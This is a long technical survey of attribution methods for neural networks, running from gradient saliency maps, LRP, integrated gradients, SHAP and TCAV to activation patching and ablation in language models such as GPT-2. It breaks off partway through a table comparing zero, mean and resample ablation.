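# Attribution to neurons and latent features in language and vision-language models

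## What attribution measures and which parts of a network it scores

Attribution scores each part of a model's computation by how much it contributed to a particular output. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell melanomas from other skin lesions in photographs. Attribution scores showed that the classifier used a red tint in the background as evidence against melanoma. When they manipulated the red in the test images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%.

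Accuracy on the original images could not have revealed that dependence. Attribution is the attempt to determine which parts of the computation produced an output and how much each part mattered. The parts can be input pixels or words, units inside the network, or training examples. Measuring how much a part mattered always involves comparing, often tacitly, what happened with what would have happened if the part had been absent, average, or taken from another input. Two methods can disagree about the same part simply because they compare it with different things.

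### Inside a transformer

Almost all the models in this literature are transformers. Given a prompt such as "In Turkey, people commonly speak", a transformer splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer in a stack then computes a result from these vectors and adds it back to them, so the vector at any depth is the token's original vector plus the results of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel between layers.

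A layer usually has two blocks. The attention block consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and what a head does is move information between positions: at "speak", a head might fetch something from "Turkey". The other block, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one position at a time and consists of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through a nonlinear function, for instance one that turns negative values into zero. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds its own fixed output vector to the stream, multiplied by that activation. (Researchers also use "activation" more loosely, for any vector of numbers inside the network.)

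After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a standard function called the softmax turns them into probabilities. Since every block only adds to the stream, the logits split into a sum, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out:

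logits = (token vector + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLPs) × output matrix

Each component's term in the sum captures only its direct contribution to the logit. A component is any internal part that one can score. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) counts anything that takes in a signal and puts out an activation, from a single neuron to a whole layer. A head in an early layer could carry "Turkey" forward in a form that does nothing by itself for the logit of "Turkish" but that a later MLP depends on completely. That head's term would be close to zero, yet removing the head would ruin the answer. A smaller problem is that transformers rescale the stream before using it, by an amount that depends on the whole vector, so the sum is exact only if one holds that rescaling fixed.

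Scoring also requires an output metric, the single number to be explained. This could be the probability of "Turkish", but many researchers prefer the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, such as "Arabic". A component that raises every logit by the same amount does not change the probabilities, and the subtraction cancels its effect. The choice of metric affects the scores. For example, a component that separates names of languages from all other words would score highly on the probability of "Turkish" but perhaps near zero on the logit difference between "Turkish" and "Arabic".

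In models that match images to text, such as the one the skin-lesion classifier is built on, the tokens are image patches and the metric is usually the similarity between the image's final vector and a caption's vector.

The gradient measures how sensitive the metric is to each number inside the network. If the gradient at some neuron is 0.3, then raising its activation by 0.01 raises the metric by about 0.003. One backward pass computes the gradients for every component at once, so they take very little computation. But gradients describe the effect of small changes, and removing a component entirely is often a large change.

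### Why a single neuron is hard to read

A correct attribution score for a neuron can be almost uninformative if the neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a vision model that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. If the language-model neuron added 0.4 to a logit, a researcher could not tell from that score which of the four kinds of input it was responding to, and switching the neuron off would remove its response to all four.

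The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network can store more concepts, or features, than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations instead of its own neuron. A direction is a pattern across many neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in a small network that had to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually all present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

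Neighbouring directions in the pentagon lie 72 degrees apart, so if all five have length one, a feature present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) along each of its two neighbours. Along the two far directions it registers at about −0.81, which a nonlinearity that zeroes negative values removes. The remaining 0.31 is called interference, and it does little harm as long as few features are present at the same time. Spaces with more dimensions can hold many more features with little interference. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with *n*.

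In 2022, the toy model's designers were unsure how far its results applied to large models. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) write in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* that there is ample evidence that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. Superposition is still distinct from neuron polysemanticity, which can have other causes. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists some of these, the simplest being that features are at right angles to one another but don't line up with the neurons.

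Bricken and colleagues use a small calculation to show another way a neuron can come to have several meanings, one that doesn't involve superposition. Their example is a model with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly in that case and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings.

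Researchers usually look for meaningful directions and score those. In the residual stream they have almost no alternative, because the individual coordinates have no special status. Rotating the whole stream and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would give a model with identical behaviour. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that learn to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large set, and these directions can be scored. Each unit of a sparse autoencoder, with its direction and its activation, is called a latent.

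The assumption that each concept corresponds to one direction has limits, because some interpretable features have a more complicated shape, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes. The case against neurons may also be weaker than it looked in 2023. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the latents of sparse autoencoders.

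### Inputs, components and training examples

Three research communities grew up around the three kinds of "part", mostly without reading each other. Explainable AI scored input features such as pixels and words, data-centric AI scored training examples, and mechanistic interpretability scored internal components. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the three solve one problem. Each looks for a function that takes a model's output on a given input and assigns a score to every member of some set, and only the set differs. The techniques recur too, and one method for each combination looks like this:

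| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Internal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Occlusion | Leave-one-out | Causal tracing |
| Gradients | Vanilla gradients | Influence functions | Attribution patching |
| Linear approximation | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

Perturbation is the most direct of the techniques because it changes something and measures the effect. Occlusion covers a patch of the image with a grey square and measures how the prediction changes. Leave-one-out deletes a training example and retrains the model. Causal tracing corrupts the activations inside the network, restores one component to its original value, and measures how much of the original output is recovered. Perturbation requires at least one extra run for every part scored, and for training examples each run is a full retraining.

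Changing one part at a time also misses interactions. If either of two attention heads can do the same job, removing only one at a time suggests that neither matters. Methods based on the Shapley value, from game theory, address this by averaging a part's effect over all subsets of the other parts. But *n* parts have 2ⁿ subsets, so in practice these methods approximate the average.

Gradient methods estimate the result of an experiment instead of running it. Vanilla gradients measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel. Influence functions estimate how the model would have changed if a training example had carried less weight. Attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing each component's activation, for all components at once, using two forward passes and one backward pass.

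Linear approximation involves making many random changes, recording the outputs, and fitting a weighted sum that predicts the output from which parts were present. The weights are the scores. LIME does this with pieces of the input, Datamodels with subsets of the training data (which requires retraining the model many times), and COAR with sets of ablated components, meaning components whose contribution has been removed. All three methods assume that the effects of the parts roughly add up.

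The shared techniques are convincing, but the scheme leaves some things out. Zhang and colleagues concede that work based on sparse autoencoders doesn't fit neatly into their three rows. The kinds of score also give different information about the same failure. For the skin-lesion classifier, a map over the pixels could show that the area around the lesion mattered, but not whether its colour or texture was responsible. A score for an internal latent that responds to red hues comes much closer to identifying the cue. Scores for training examples could point to the photographs from which the classifier learned to use it.

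### Active, correlated, causal

Consider a latent in a chat model that sometimes refuses requests. Three claims about it sound alike:

- It is active: on this prompt, its activation is above zero.
- It correlates with refusal: over a thousand prompts, its activation tends to be higher on the ones the model refuses.
- It causes refusal: when a researcher sets it to zero, the model answers requests it would otherwise have refused.

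Much of the confusion in this field comes from presenting evidence for one of the weaker claims as if it supported the last. Labels for latents are a common example. Researchers collect the texts or images on which a latent is most active and summarise them as, say, "red hue". The label may predict very well when the latent will be active, but that accuracy is not evidence about what the latent does to the output.

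In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort interpretability claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. They use refusal as an example. If a layer's activations predict refusal, a researcher may conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. An earlier layer could hold a different concept that affects both these activations and the answer. An intervention that changes the refusal rate supports a causal claim, but only under the conditions tested. It doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals).

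The counterfactual rung concerns single cases. Attribution for one prompt belongs there because its question is whether a different activation would have changed the answer to that prompt. Unlike with a patient, a researcher can run a network twice on the same prompt with one edit as the only difference, which answers the question for that edit on that prompt. The difficulty Joshi and colleagues raise concerns edits that nobody has run.

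Activations can correlate with a property without affecting the model's answer, and the reverse also happens. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers that count objects. The standard test for decodable information is a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. In the final layer, probes could recover the count from the tokens for the objects, but replacing those tokens' activations had no effect on the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing the object tokens' activations changed answers, even though probes could recover little about the count from them.

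Language models show a similar gap. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), ablating latents that ranked highly for both a probe and the model's gradients flipped between 13% and 27% of true-or-false answers, depending on how many latents were ablated. Ablating the same number of latents that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random ones flipped 1%. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) found in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that, on the Turkey prompt, ablating the latent with the strongest association barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

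So an intervention is better evidence than a correlation, but it is easy to read too much into one that has no effect. A model can hold the same information along several directions, and deleting one may leave the rest intact. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shows this on Dyck, a bracket-matching task. Deleting the direction that a probe had found cut the model's accuracy by nearly a third, but a new probe fitted after the deletion recovered the information as well as before. By the same reasoning, a deletion that does no harm doesn't show that the model ignores the information, since the model may be using another copy.

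## From pixels and words to hidden units, 2013 to 2020

Early work on attribution was mostly about images. By 2013 the standard image classifiers were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a grid of activations, called a channel, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Later filters take the channels of earlier ones as input. These networks were good at naming the object in a photograph, but there was no simple way to tell which part of the photograph had led to the answer.

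### Gradients as heatmaps

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, reasoned from the linear case. If the score for "dog" were a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel mattered. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image it behaves almost as if it were, and the gradient supplies the weights. With F for the score of the class and xᵢ for the value of pixel i, the method computes

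saliency of pixel i = |∂F/∂xᵢ|

A saliency map, or heatmap, shows how sensitive a network's output is to each pixel. For colour images, it uses the largest of the three colour channels' values at each pixel. Computing the map takes one backward pass. Simonyan and colleagues expected the most sensitive pixels to lie on the object, and used the maps to locate objects in a competition on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but their network was never given any information about where objects were.

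Sensitivity is not the same as contribution. In a linear model, a feature with a large weight contributes nothing if its value is zero. Multiplying the gradient by the input takes account of this:

gradient × input for feature i = xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, describe gradient × input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. They also show that it can fail with the most common nonlinearity, the ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. A ReLU's gradient is zero whenever it is off, even if being off matters. They trained a network to detect whether two DNA patterns, GATA and CAGATG, occurred in the same sequence, and gradient × input missed GATA. Their own method, DeepLIFT, found both patterns by comparing each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input.

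The function f(x) = min(x, 1) is a simple example of this problem, known as saturation. It rises with x until x reaches 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient × input gives x an attribution of 2 × 0 = 0. Yet setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0, so x is responsible for all of it.

### Dividing up the whole output

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and divides it up. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the class score as a quantity of "relevance" that each layer passes down to the one below without gaining or losing any. If neuron k has relevance Rₖ, the share that goes to neuron i below it is

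Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

where aᵢ is the lower neuron's activation and wᵢₖ is the weight connecting the two. Suppose a neuron has relevance 1 and two inputs that contribute 3 and −1 to it. They receive 1.5 and −0.5, which still add up to 1. If the contributions were 3 and −2.9, the shares would be 30 and −29, so one practical version of the rule enlarges the denominator slightly, at the cost of losing some relevance on the way.

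In Bach and colleagues' heatmaps for photographs of aeroplanes, blue sky seemed to count as evidence for an aeroplane. The classifier was of an older type, not a neural network. *What is relevant in a text document?* applied the same procedure, LRP, to words. Shrikumar and colleagues proved that in a network built from ReLUs, LRP's basic rule reduces to gradient × input if the denominator includes the bias terms (the constants added at each neuron). In that form, the rule also gives 0 in the saturation example.

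Integrated gradients deals with saturation by looking at more than one point. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, choose a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of a signal, such as a black image, and average the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the saturation example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, which equals f(2) − f(0). The match is guaranteed by a property called completeness:

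Σᵢ IGᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

The scores from integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, one replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points and uses completeness to check whether there were enough points. In a model that predicts what type of answer a question calls for, the method showed that the word "charles" counted as a sign of a yes/no question.

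Sundararajan and colleagues argued from axioms because they could not find an experiment that distinguished a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model. One axiom requires that two networks computing the same function get the same scores, however they are built. Another requires that inputs with identical roles and values get equal scores. Among methods that integrate gradients along a path, only integrated gradients, which uses a straight line, guarantees that second property. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that such uniqueness proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance, so integrated gradients still depends on assumptions.

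The baseline is probably the assumption that matters most in practice. With a baseline of 1.5 instead of 0, the saturation example gives a score of 0, because f(2) and f(1.5) are equal. With a black baseline, any black pixel scores 0, even if its blackness identifies the object.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which applies the Shapley value to input features. A feature's score is the change in the expected prediction when that feature is revealed, averaged over every order in which the features could be revealed one at a time. The scores add up to the difference between the prediction for this input and the average prediction. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive method has this property and two others: a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes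 at least as much in every combination. Kernel SHAP estimates the scores by fitting a weighted linear regression to a sample of feature combinations, which avoids running the model on all of them.

The theorem covers the exact values, but the estimates usually also assume that features are independent of one another, which is plainly false for neighbouring pixels. Filling in masked pixels as if they were independent produces images unlike anything in the training data, and the model's responses to those images then affect the scores.

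Two attribution methods can disagree even when both are backed by proofs. For min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the path. The Shapley value gives each input ½, because raising either one alone leaves the minimum at zero, so the credit goes to whichever is raised last, and each is last in half the orderings. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. Zhang and colleagues describe a later result that helps explain such disagreements. Eight popular methods, including plain gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and Kernel SHAP, fit a simple model to the network around one input and differ only in which nearby inputs they consider and how they measure the error of the fit.

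### The sanity checks of 2018

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heatmaps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of a trained ImageNet classifier with random numbers, block by block from the output down, and recomputed the heatmaps at each of 17 steps. In another test, they compared heatmaps from networks trained on correct labels with heatmaps from networks trained to memorise shuffled ones. A heatmap that stays the same in these tests can't be explaining what the network learned.

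Besides the methods above, they tested three popular variants:

- Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back, which gives cleaner-looking pictures.
- GradCAM works on the last convolutional layer. It averages the gradient over each channel k to get a weight αₖ, and the heatmap is ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ), where Aᵏ is the channel's grid of activations.
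- Guided GradCAM multiplies the two maps together.

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heatmaps changed as more of the network was randomized. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed, but Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps barely changed however much of the network was random. Integrated gradients and gradient × input had mixed results. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks had been randomized, but the signs of the scores were scrambled almost immediately, so the rank correlation with the original signed scores fell to about zero. The outline probably remained because both methods multiply by the input, which shows through even when the gradients are noise. A person who judged these maps by eye, or looked only at their absolute values, could easily have missed the change. Adebayo and colleagues also found that some heatmaps closely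 resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no trained model.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) raise a good objection to the tests. Most of the test images contain a single centred object, and an untrained network may respond mainly to that object too. If so, a method can produce similar maps for trained and untrained networks without being at fault. They paired photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of classes. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso in the trained network and both objects in the untrained one. Guided backpropagation may therefore not deserve its bad reputation, but the same result suggests that passing the test is weak evidence for a method. Researchers still use guided backpropagation,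 including on vision transformers, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

### Scores for hidden units

By the time of the sanity checks, some researchers had already begun to score what lies between input and output. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, began with concepts that people already have. Their method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), could measure how much "striped" matters to "zebra" as follows. A researcher collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, runs both through the network, and trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart at some layer. The vector v at right angles to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector. For each zebra image x, the sensitivity to stripes is

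S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

where a(x) is the layer's activations and h is the rest of the network, from that layer to the zebra logit. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra images for which S is positive. Any set of images yields some vector, even a random set, so Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times, and rejected concepts whose scores did not differ reliably from 0.5.

Tests on two widely used image classifiers showed that "red" mattered for fire engines, "female" was highly relevant to aprons, and a particular race was linked to ping-pong balls. In a model that graded diabetic eye disease, a sign typical of moderate disease had a high score for mild cases, and the model often graded mild cases as moderate.

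TCAV can only find concepts that somebody thinks to test. Its score counts the images with positive sensitivity but ignores how large the sensitivity is. The vector captures whatever separates the two sets of photographs, which may not be the intended concept. For example, when Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" vector, pinstripes ranked highest.

Neuron conductance starts from the network's own units. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, used the chain rule to work out how much of the integrated-gradients score flows through a hidden neuron y:

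Cond(y) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y)(∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

*Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) showed that conductance is equivalent to path integrated gradients. It can be computed by following the neuron's activation as the input moves from the baseline to its actual value, and adding up each small change in activation multiplied by the gradient at that point. If the x in min(x, 1) were a neuron's activation instead of an input, its conductance would be 1, whereas gradient × activation would be 0. Completeness also holds, so the conductances of all the neurons in any one layer add up to F(x) − F(x′).

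Dhamdhere and colleagues checked the conductance scores by ablation. In an ImageNet classifier with 5,484 filters, ablating an average of 3.7 high-conductance filters was enough to change the prediction. Conductance had a correlation of 0.79 with the effect of ablating single filters, and 0.88 in a model that classified the sentiment of reviews. The simpler gradient × activation had higher correlations, 0.92 and 0.99, which they consider an artefact because ablating one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient. Their explanation is reasonable if ablation is only a rough check on importance, but a researcher who wants to predict the effects of ablation has reason to prefer the simpler score.

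Conductance covers the whole prediction, including concepts that nobody thought to test, but it doesn't identify those concepts. Dhamdhere and colleagues concluded that certain filters in the sentiment model handled negation only after reading the sentences with the highest conductance for those filters.

*Neuron Shapley* (2020) applies the Shapley value to neurons, scoring each one's contribution to a network's successes and failures. An adaptive algorithm reduces the computation needed to estimate these scores. The method identified neurons responsible for predictions that were biased against minorities. It does not show what the neurons respond to, and the paper recommends combining it with other tools.

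*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) extended LRP with a method called concept relevance propagation. LRP computes a relevance for every channel as it works backward through the network, then merges these into a single heatmap. Concept relevance propagation follows only the relevance that passes through a chosen channel, so each channel can have its own heatmap. A researcher can then see how much a channel mattered and where in the image its evidence lay. If the channel is polysemantic, though, the heatmap is not enough to tell which of its meanings was involved.

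The methods built for inputs remained in use alongside these. Researchers later applied integrated gradients and relevance propagation to components of language models, and SHAP to the latents of sparse autoencoders.

### What a heatmap leaves out

Kim and colleagues also tested how well people read heatmaps. They trained classifiers on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written in the image, and measured how much each classifier relied on the caption by testing it on photographs without captions. They showed 50 people heatmaps and asked how much the picture and the caption had each mattered. People answered correctly 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

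That question was about location, which heatmaps are supposed to show well. But even a perfectly clear heatmap would show only which parts of the input the model relied on, not which concept it used, so it could not have singled out the red tint in the skin-lesion photographs.

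## Activation patching and ablation, 2020 to 2023

Starting in 2020, language model researchers scored components by replacing one component's activation with a value from a different run of the model and measuring how the output changed. The replacement could come from a run on a sentence that differed in one word, so the score, unlike a heatmap, was tied to a particular piece of information.

### Gender in GPT-2

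The method came from causal mediation analysis, a branch of causal inference. The standard example is a drug that gives some patients a headache. They take aspirin for it, and the aspirin also affects the disease. So the drug affects the disease both directly and indirectly, through the aspirin, which is called the mediator. *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this analysis to OpenAI's GPT-2 language models, treating neurons and attention heads as mediators.

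One of their prompts was "The nurse said that". As the output metric they used a ratio of probabilities:

y = P("he") / P("she")

GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so y was about 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", y rose to 13.1. They defined three effects, each as a proportional change in y:

- The total effect is the change when the word itself changes. Here it is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.
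- The direct effect is the change when the word becomes "man" but the mediator keeps the activation it had for "nurse".
- The indirect effect is the change when the word stays "nurse" but the mediator takes the activation it has for "man".

The indirect effect is the component's attribution score. If a neuron had an indirect effect of 2, changing that neuron alone would triple y, from 0.14 to 0.42.

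Vig and colleagues tested neurons on prompts that combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions. They tested attention heads on sentences like "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", swapping "she" for "he" and comparing the probabilities of the continuations "was caring", which fits the nurse, and "was screaming", which fits the farmer. The effects were concentrated in a small part of the network. In GPT-2 small, changing 10 attention heads together had as large an effect as changing all 144, and the first six heads selected were all in layers 4 and 5. Changing about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of changing all of them, and most of those neurons were in the word embeddings and the first layer.

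These figures need some care. In an extended version, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), the same group reported that many heads reduce the effect, so the 10 heads match a net total in which other heads pull the opposite way. The total effect also mixes bias with ordinary grammar. A model with no bias about nurses would have y = 1 on the original prompt, and its total effect would still be about 12, because "he" is the right pronoun for a man. A neuron with a high score therefore carries gender, but not necessarily a stereotype. (Studies from 2025 and 2026 look for race and gender in latents instead.)

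The extended version also compared the effect of changing all heads at once with the sum of their separate effects. The two differed by between 0.7% and 11.3%, which suggests that scoring heads one at a time loses little accuracy for this behaviour. It worked less well for other behaviours.

### Three runs and a score

The general procedure is now called activation patching, though "causal tracing" and "interchange intervention" are also in use. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

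1. In the clean run, the model processes a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores the activations of its components.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes a prompt with a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in".
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the stored clean value. Everything downstream of it then runs as normal.

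With the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" as the metric, the normalised score is

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The score is (1 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5, so patching the component closes half of the gap. "Rome" is 2.7 times as likely as "Paris" before the patch, and "Paris" is 2.7 times as likely as "Rome" after it. A negative score means the component's clean activation pushes the model further from the clean answer.

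Scoring the 144 heads of GPT-2 small with activation patching takes 144 patched runs for each pair of prompts. Attribution patching later eliminated most of these runs by using gradients to estimate the effect of each patch.

### Facts and names

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a version of activation patching they called causal tracing to look for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. Their clean prompts were incomplete statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". They corrupted each prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle". Then they restored the clean activations one at a time, at every layer and token position.

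Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream only at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. When Meng and colleagues restored early-layer activations but held the MLPs at their corrupted values, the restoration no longer had an effect. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve stored facts about the subject, and that attention then carries the result to the end of the prompt. As a further test, they rewrote facts by changing the weights of one middle MLP layer. On a standard benchmark, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

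Later in 2022, Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced a whole behaviour through GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. In a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. For the corrupted sentences, the researchers replaced the three name mentions with three different, unrelated names, so that no name appeared twice.

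Wang and colleagues wanted to separate a head's own contribution to the logits from what it does through other heads, so they developed path patching. It replaces a head's output only along chosen routes, for instance the route to the logits that avoids all other attention heads. They found the heads that affect the logits directly, then the heads that affect those, and so on back to the input. The main steps run as follows:

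- At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has already appeared, and record where.
- At the end of the sentence, four "S-inhibition" heads pick up that signal and steer later heads away from "John".
- Three "name mover" heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Two more heads, the negative name movers, lower the logit of the name they attend to. The circuit, the part of the network responsible for the behaviour, has 26 heads in total. It kept 87% of the logit difference when the activations of all other heads were replaced by averages.

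If GPT-2 finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, as the circuit suggests, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. An extra sentence about Mary raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%, whereas one about John lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. The task is still used as a test bed, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

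### Choices that change the score

Meng and colleagues patched clean values into a corrupted run, while Vig's and Wang's groups patched altered values into a normal run. The two directions can give opposite results. Suppose the model needs both head A and head B to produce an answer. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run has no effect, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone in a clean run destroys the answer. If either head is enough by itself, restoring A brings back the answer and corrupting A does no harm. Clean-into-corrupted patching therefore tests whether a component is sufficient, and corrupted-into-clean patching tests whether it is necessary. Zhang and Nanda tested only clean-into-corrupted patching, but they compared most of the other choices involved in patching.

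The method of corruption strongly affected the results. When Zhang and Nanda (2023) replaced Meng et al.'s noise with matched token swaps, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower", the clear peak in patching effect in the MLPs around layer 16 largely disappeared. Across settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. They suggest that noise puts the model into states that never occur in normal use, and they found some evidence for this in the indirect-object task. On clean prompts, the name mover heads give 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. After a token swap, they attend just as selectively, but to the other name. After noise, they split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other, and restoring the S-inhibition heads recovers much less of the logit difference than it does after a swap.

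Zhang and Nanda recommend token swaps where possible, but they don't dismiss the results obtained with noise. In some arithmetic tasks, swaps gave the sharper peaks. Swaps can also miss components that have about the same activation in both runs. For example, the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both landmarks in European capitals, so a component that represents "landmark" would score near zero even if the model's answer depends on it.

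The choice of tokens to corrupt matters for a similar reason. Patching detected at most one of the three name movers when Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", but nearly every variant of the method detected all three when they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead. Changing the second "John" leaves both names in the sentence and alters only which one is repeated, so patching traces the information about repetition instead of the names themselves.

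Probability is a risky metric because it cannot fall below zero. After a token swap, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that, and one of the two negative name movers went undetected. With three unrelated names, the probability was 0.0005, and both went undetected. The logit difference revealed both negative name movers in each case.

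Patching several adjacent layers together can also exaggerate a peak. Meng's group patched MLPs this way. Zhang and Nanda found that the peak from joint patching was 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects from patching each layer separately. With single layers, the peak at layer 15 was fairly weak. Recalling facts may still depend on the middle MLPs, but much of the original peak's sharpness came from the noise and the grouping of layers.

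### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Ablations commonly replace an activation f(x) in one of three ways, which Cirillo and colleagues write as f(x) ← 0, f(x) ← the average of f over a dataset, and f(x) ← f(x̃), where x̃ is another input. These replacements correspond to different questions. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on the current prompt, an average of 4 over a reference dataset, and a value of 1 on some other prompt, and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the logit difference. The three replacements then reduce the logit difference by 2.5, 0.5 and 2, respectively.

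| Ablation | New activation | Question | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What if the neuron had added nothing? | 2.5 |
| Mean | 4 | How much does it matter that this prompt differs from the average? | 0.5 |
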